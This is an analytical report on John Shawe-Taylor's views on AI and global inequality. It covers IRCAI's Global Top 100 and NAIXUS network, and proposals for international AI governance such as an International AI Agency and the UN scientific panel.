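At IRCAI's public launch in March 2021, Shawe-Taylor spoke for nearly 14 minutes on the centre's history, vision, network and work with UNESCO, according to the list of recordings in *IRCAI official launch as a virtual conference, 2021* (2021). In the one sentence GOV.SI quotes, he said that IRCAI had "active cooperation with a wide range of international organizations" and intended to expand it. He also invited listeners to join the projects on IRCAI's website, but this invitation did not cover what countries should agree on.

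Before the launch, IRCAI prepared slides for possible partners, with the names of Shawe-Taylor and three colleagues on the cover. In them IRCAI said it aimed to "promote European values in AI" while building links with researchers in the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also listed "Extending sphere of influence beyond Europe" among the attractions of working with it. It is unclear which of the four, if any, wrote these words. They fit poorly with Shawe-Taylor's complaint in 2019 that datasets carried a Western way of seeing things. The two views are compatible, since a European privacy rule may protect a Kenyan patient just as well, but exporting values is a different kind of cooperation from the one he had described.

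Shawe-Taylor signed the preface to the *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2021* by Evans, Preziuso and Orlic (2022). He wrote that IRCAI wanted to influence what people use AI for, and "the humanity of its implementation", through a partnership with researchers and practitioners in every region. IRCAI (2021) had used much of the same wording in an unsigned note after the launch, so the preface may be partly the centre's standard text. It is still the closest he has come to a signed statement on global cooperation, and he did not mention governments in it.

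There are no known remarks by Shawe-Taylor from the centre's founding in 2020. The speakers in the Government of Slovenia's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* are the minister, Jernej Pikalo, and Mitja Jermol of the Jožef Stefan Institute.

In 2022 and 2023 IRCAI held four online events with Slovenia's mission to the UN in New York. The programmes in IRCAI's *World Series events on AI* list Shawe-Taylor as a speaker at all four, in slots as short as three minutes. On 4 May 2022 he had five minutes to introduce NAIXUS, a network of research centres. IRCAI's (2022) account of that event quotes a UNESCO official and the Japanese and Slovenian ambassadors, but not him. The Slovenian ambassador, Boštjan Malovrh, argued for cooperation most directly, saying that "no country and entity can achieve this alone".

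### Computing, data and poorer countries

Shawe-Taylor's own argument begins with the cost of trial and error. A team building an AI system chooses the model's size, the data and many training settings, then checks the result and tries again. He told Synced in 2019 that people were solving problems by using enormous amounts of computing and data and "trying every possible way". Big companies can afford this, but people in developing countries cannot.

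If one training run costs $1,000, testing 300 variants costs $300,000. A theory that could narrow the choice to three would reduce that to $3,000. This is why Shawe-Taylor thought the fundamental challenge was to develop methods that researchers understand better, so that they do not need hundreds of experiments to get something working. This conclusion is natural for a theorist, and it makes his own field part of the answer to global inequality.

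Theory has not replaced trial and error since then. Poorer teams have probably gained more from companies that publish trained models than from theory, because anyone can download and adapt these models for much less than it costs to build one. But a downloaded model also retains what it learned from its developers' data, which makes Shawe-Taylor's second point more important.

Shawe-Taylor complained about Western data and said that systems would be more useful if they learned from "data that is more relevant to the task". For example, a program trained to recognise crop disease from photographs of European farms may do badly on cassava in Tanzania. The OECD has described the same problem, noting that most datasets on African languages are not yet openly available, so local developers often have to use unrepresentative data from developed countries.

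Good local data requires local people who know how to collect it. Shawe-Taylor wanted to give African researchers training, resources and "potentially computers", and to teach them to set up problems so that their work could make a difference. He praised Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa, two networks that were building a broad base of African researchers, and called this the right way to apply AI to developing countries' problems. He also wanted to extend the work beyond Africa, and had applied for British funding to build a more cross-cultural education system with South American, Indian and African partners. Local researchers in the African programme could choose their problems, but they still depended on foreign funding, which came from Canada's International Development Research Centre.

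In April 2019 he attended a workshop in Nairobi on a research network for sub-Saharan Africa. AI4D (2019), a programme on AI for development in Africa, published an interview with him from the workshop, mostly about education. He thought that within five years AI could help people learn at their own level and pace and gain skills for available jobs. He called AI a tool and said it was important not to get confused by thinking of it "as somehow taking over". He made this remark in passing, and it is unclear whether he meant that a takeover is impossible or only that it is the wrong way to think about the systems of the time. He immediately added that AI had "many, many risks" and that people were already misusing it. He later told Synced that people should not end up run by robots, a comment that also touches on loss of control.

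Researchers at UNESCO and UCL later took up the question of cost in *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* by Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues (2025). Shawe-Taylor is not among its six authors or in its acknowledgements, though his co-chair, María Pérez-Ortiz, is an author. They tested three ways of using less energy to run a language model:

- Storing the model's numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization, saved up to 44%.
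- Shortening the questions and answers saved over 50%.
- Replacing a large general model with a small one trained for a particular job saved up to 90%.

The largest saving applies to specialised, repetitive tasks such as translation and summarising, and a small model would not replace a large one for every task. The experiments also involved running finished models, whereas Shawe-Taylor was talking about the cost of developing them. Even so, the experiments support his general view that people with few resources can get good results by choosing methods carefully.

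Verdadero and colleagues also report that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power, and that 2.6 billion people worldwide were offline in 2025. The lack of internet access limits Shawe-Taylor's forecast about education. Chatbots that can explain a subject at almost any level did arrive within the five years he forecast, but people who are offline cannot use them.

The report's estimate that ChatGPT uses about 310 gigawatt-hours a year needs correcting. It is based on a billion queries a day at 0.34 watt-hours each, which gives only about 124 gigawatt-hours. Reaching 310 would require about 2.5 billion queries a day.

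### The Global Top 100

The Global Top 100 is IRCAI's list of AI projects that serve the SDGs. Any company, university, charity or public body can enter. In the first round, in 2021, reviewers judged how much a project depended on AI, what it did for the SDGs, whether it had a working prototype or research paper, and how ethical it was. They then sorted the projects into four categories, from "outstanding" to "early stage".

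The first results showed that IRCAI was far from the partnership of all regions described in Shawe-Taylor's preface. Europe and North America supplied about three quarters of the projects and Africa 6.4%. About 65% of the projects came from private companies. Evans and colleagues pointed out that many projects were meant for use in other regions. That helps, but Shawe-Taylor referred to local researchers solving local problems, and a European company designing a tool for Africa does not fit that description.

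The percentages in the report fit a total of 110 projects, seven of them African. If those were all the entrants, nearly all of them made the list of 100, and a project's category is a better guide to its quality than its inclusion on the list.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Entrants showed little substantive awareness of ethics, though it was one of the four criteria. Some seemed to have attached SDGs to an existing product, and about a third claimed to serve more than four goals. However, many founders said they needed contacts and visibility more than money, and a list can provide those cheaply.

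The latest list (2025) looks more balanced at the top. Applicants came from over 30 countries, and four of the twelve projects that IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026) presents as outstanding are African. Nigeria's uLearn produces science lessons in indigenous languages, Kenya's Ishara AI translates Kenyan Sign Language, and Morocco's ToumAI offers voice services in African languages and dialects that most technology doesn't support. These are good examples of what Shawe-Taylor wanted from local data. However, twelve selected projects cannot show whether Africa's share of all entries has grown.

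IRCAI says the new entries are more mature and more ethical, and have clearer evidence of impact, but its announcement gives no figures for any of this. One outstanding project, Germany's Child Growth Monitor, is a phone app that detects malnutrition in young children from video. The announcement describes only what the app does, not results such as how many malnourished children got treatment sooner because of it.

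IRCAI has sometimes done more than provide publicity. In July 2025, IRCAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, chose 23 start-ups for a fellowship that pays for trial versions of climate projects using AI and cloud computing. The fellowship directly addresses the cost of computing, although AWS also stands to gain customers from it.

IRCAI also ran the AI for Equity Challenge with AWS and Zindi, a platform for data science contests. According to IT News Africa (2025), an Ethiopian, Yisak Berhanu, won with simple models built in LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees and can run on an ordinary computer. He intended his solution for Tanzania and offered to help health organisations there use it. The competition therefore produced a working model by an African researcher without huge computing power, much as Shawe-Taylor had hoped, but the offer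 of help does not show that patients have benefited.

### The NAIXUS network

NAIXUS is IRCAI's attempt to make such cooperation permanent. IRCAI founded it with the research organisations Data-Pop Alliance and ELLIS Alicante, and launched it in May 2022 with more than 30 partners. The partners in IRCAI's *NAIXUS Network* come from 19 countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania, Pakistan, Brazil and Mexico. They are supposed to agree on research agendas, exchange staff and work on joint projects. The network also aims to build UNESCO's policy recommendations into its research.

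IRCAI modelled NAIXUS on earlier European networks, including NeuroCOLT and PASCAL, which Shawe-Taylor coordinated. IRCAI says those networks provided about €50 million in funding. NAIXUS membership is free, and IRCAI has announced no comparable budget for it, so members have to do most of the work themselves. IRCAI also expects each partner to show that it has data, powerful computers and support staff. This requirement makes joint projects easier, but it could exclude the institutions that most need help.

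NAIXUS's clearest known output is its part in the AI for Equity Challenge. Al Bawaba's *IRCAI and Zindi announce winning solutions of the AI for Equity Challenge* reported that members of the network judged and mentored the entrants. IRCAI's description of NAIXUS otherwise consists of plans and lists no finished joint research.

Founding more centres would also spread the work. In 2025 IRCAI said it was helping to prepare applications for similar ones in Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Ghana and New Zealand. A centre in Ghana with its own money and staff would probably do more for local research than another membership in a network run from Ljubljana.

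### Is capacity building enough?

Nobody has to join NAIXUS, and no court can enforce the Recommendation. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that AI needs stronger institutions and call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They say voluntary commitments have a role but "cannot substitute for public authority". They do not discuss IRCAI or the Recommendation, but their argument applies to both.

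They give four reasons. AI is developing faster than governments can pass laws or hire regulators. Countries are adopting different rules, while companies operate and harms spread across borders. Leading companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny and liability. Without deliberate action, a few countries will get the benefits while everyone shares the risks.

The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments regulate, and give them a place to share information about the most advanced systems. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without a universal treaty and without waiting for the United States and China.

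The proposal is more modest than its name suggests. Chesterman and Hall include capacity building among the agency's jobs and do not say how it would force a company to do anything. The agency's main advantage over present arrangements would be a permanent staff who could compare tests and incidents from many countries.

The best reply is that rules are of little use until governments can understand and apply them. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaigners. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. She wants countries to first build a shared science of AI by connecting existing safety reports, strengthening the institutes that test models and doing more research in the open.

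Tshilidzi Marwala, who spoke at the NAIXUS launch and is now rector of the United Nations University, makes a similar point about people. In the university's *You Can’t Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*, he says policymakers need to know enough to recognise when a company's claims do not hold up. If an agency's poorer members lacked such policymakers, they would depend on the judgement of richer members. In a UNESCO survey that IRCAI presented at its launch, the African governments that responded asked for support with standards, policy advice and capacity building.

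The reply is persuasive about what weak regulators need, but less so about restraining powerful companies. A well-trained official in Accra still cannot inspect a model on a Californian company's servers unless the company agrees or American law requires it. Finlay's own example also supports creating an agency early rather than putting science first. She praises the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments founded in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, and credits its shared framework with helping to make flying safer.

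An agency without the United States and China would also have trouble inspecting the leading models, and Chesterman and Hall accept that both countries are indispensable in the long run. In Fudan University's *Interview with Huw Roberts* (2026), Roberts expects geopolitics and disputes over the science to keep affecting AI governance. Capacity building can at least go ahead while the two countries disagree.

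### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

The UN has started with evidence and discussion. In early 2026, the General Assembly confirmed the 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said their job was to give all countries a shared baseline of analysis, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). The panel released its first assessment on 1 July. Governments, companies, scientists and campaigners then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia.

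Every country has a seat at the Dialogue. This matters because developed countries dominate most international efforts to govern AI, and most developing countries have little influence over its direction, according to UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025). Days before the meeting, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a forum led by the United States instead. Chesterman and Hall objected that he had left out the UN. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose rules on a country or company, and Chesterman and Hall see them as a beginning.

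At the February session that Digital Watch Observatory recorded, Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the panel, said that accounts of AI's social effects were all coming from the West and asked what was happening in India. Shawe-Taylor had made the same complaint about training data. A panel with members from many regions is well placed to look for the missing evidence, but it cannot settle where AI is going. Yoshua Bengio, another member and a leading AI researcher, warned that scientists themselves disagree about that, and argued that policymakers must pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen. If he is right, governments cannot wait for the shared science to be complete before they act.

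Shawe-Taylor has made no known public statement on an AI treaty, a global agency, the UN panel or the Geneva meeting. In Nairobi he said that people must guard against and counter the misuse of AI, but he did not say which institutions should do this or whether they would need legal powers.
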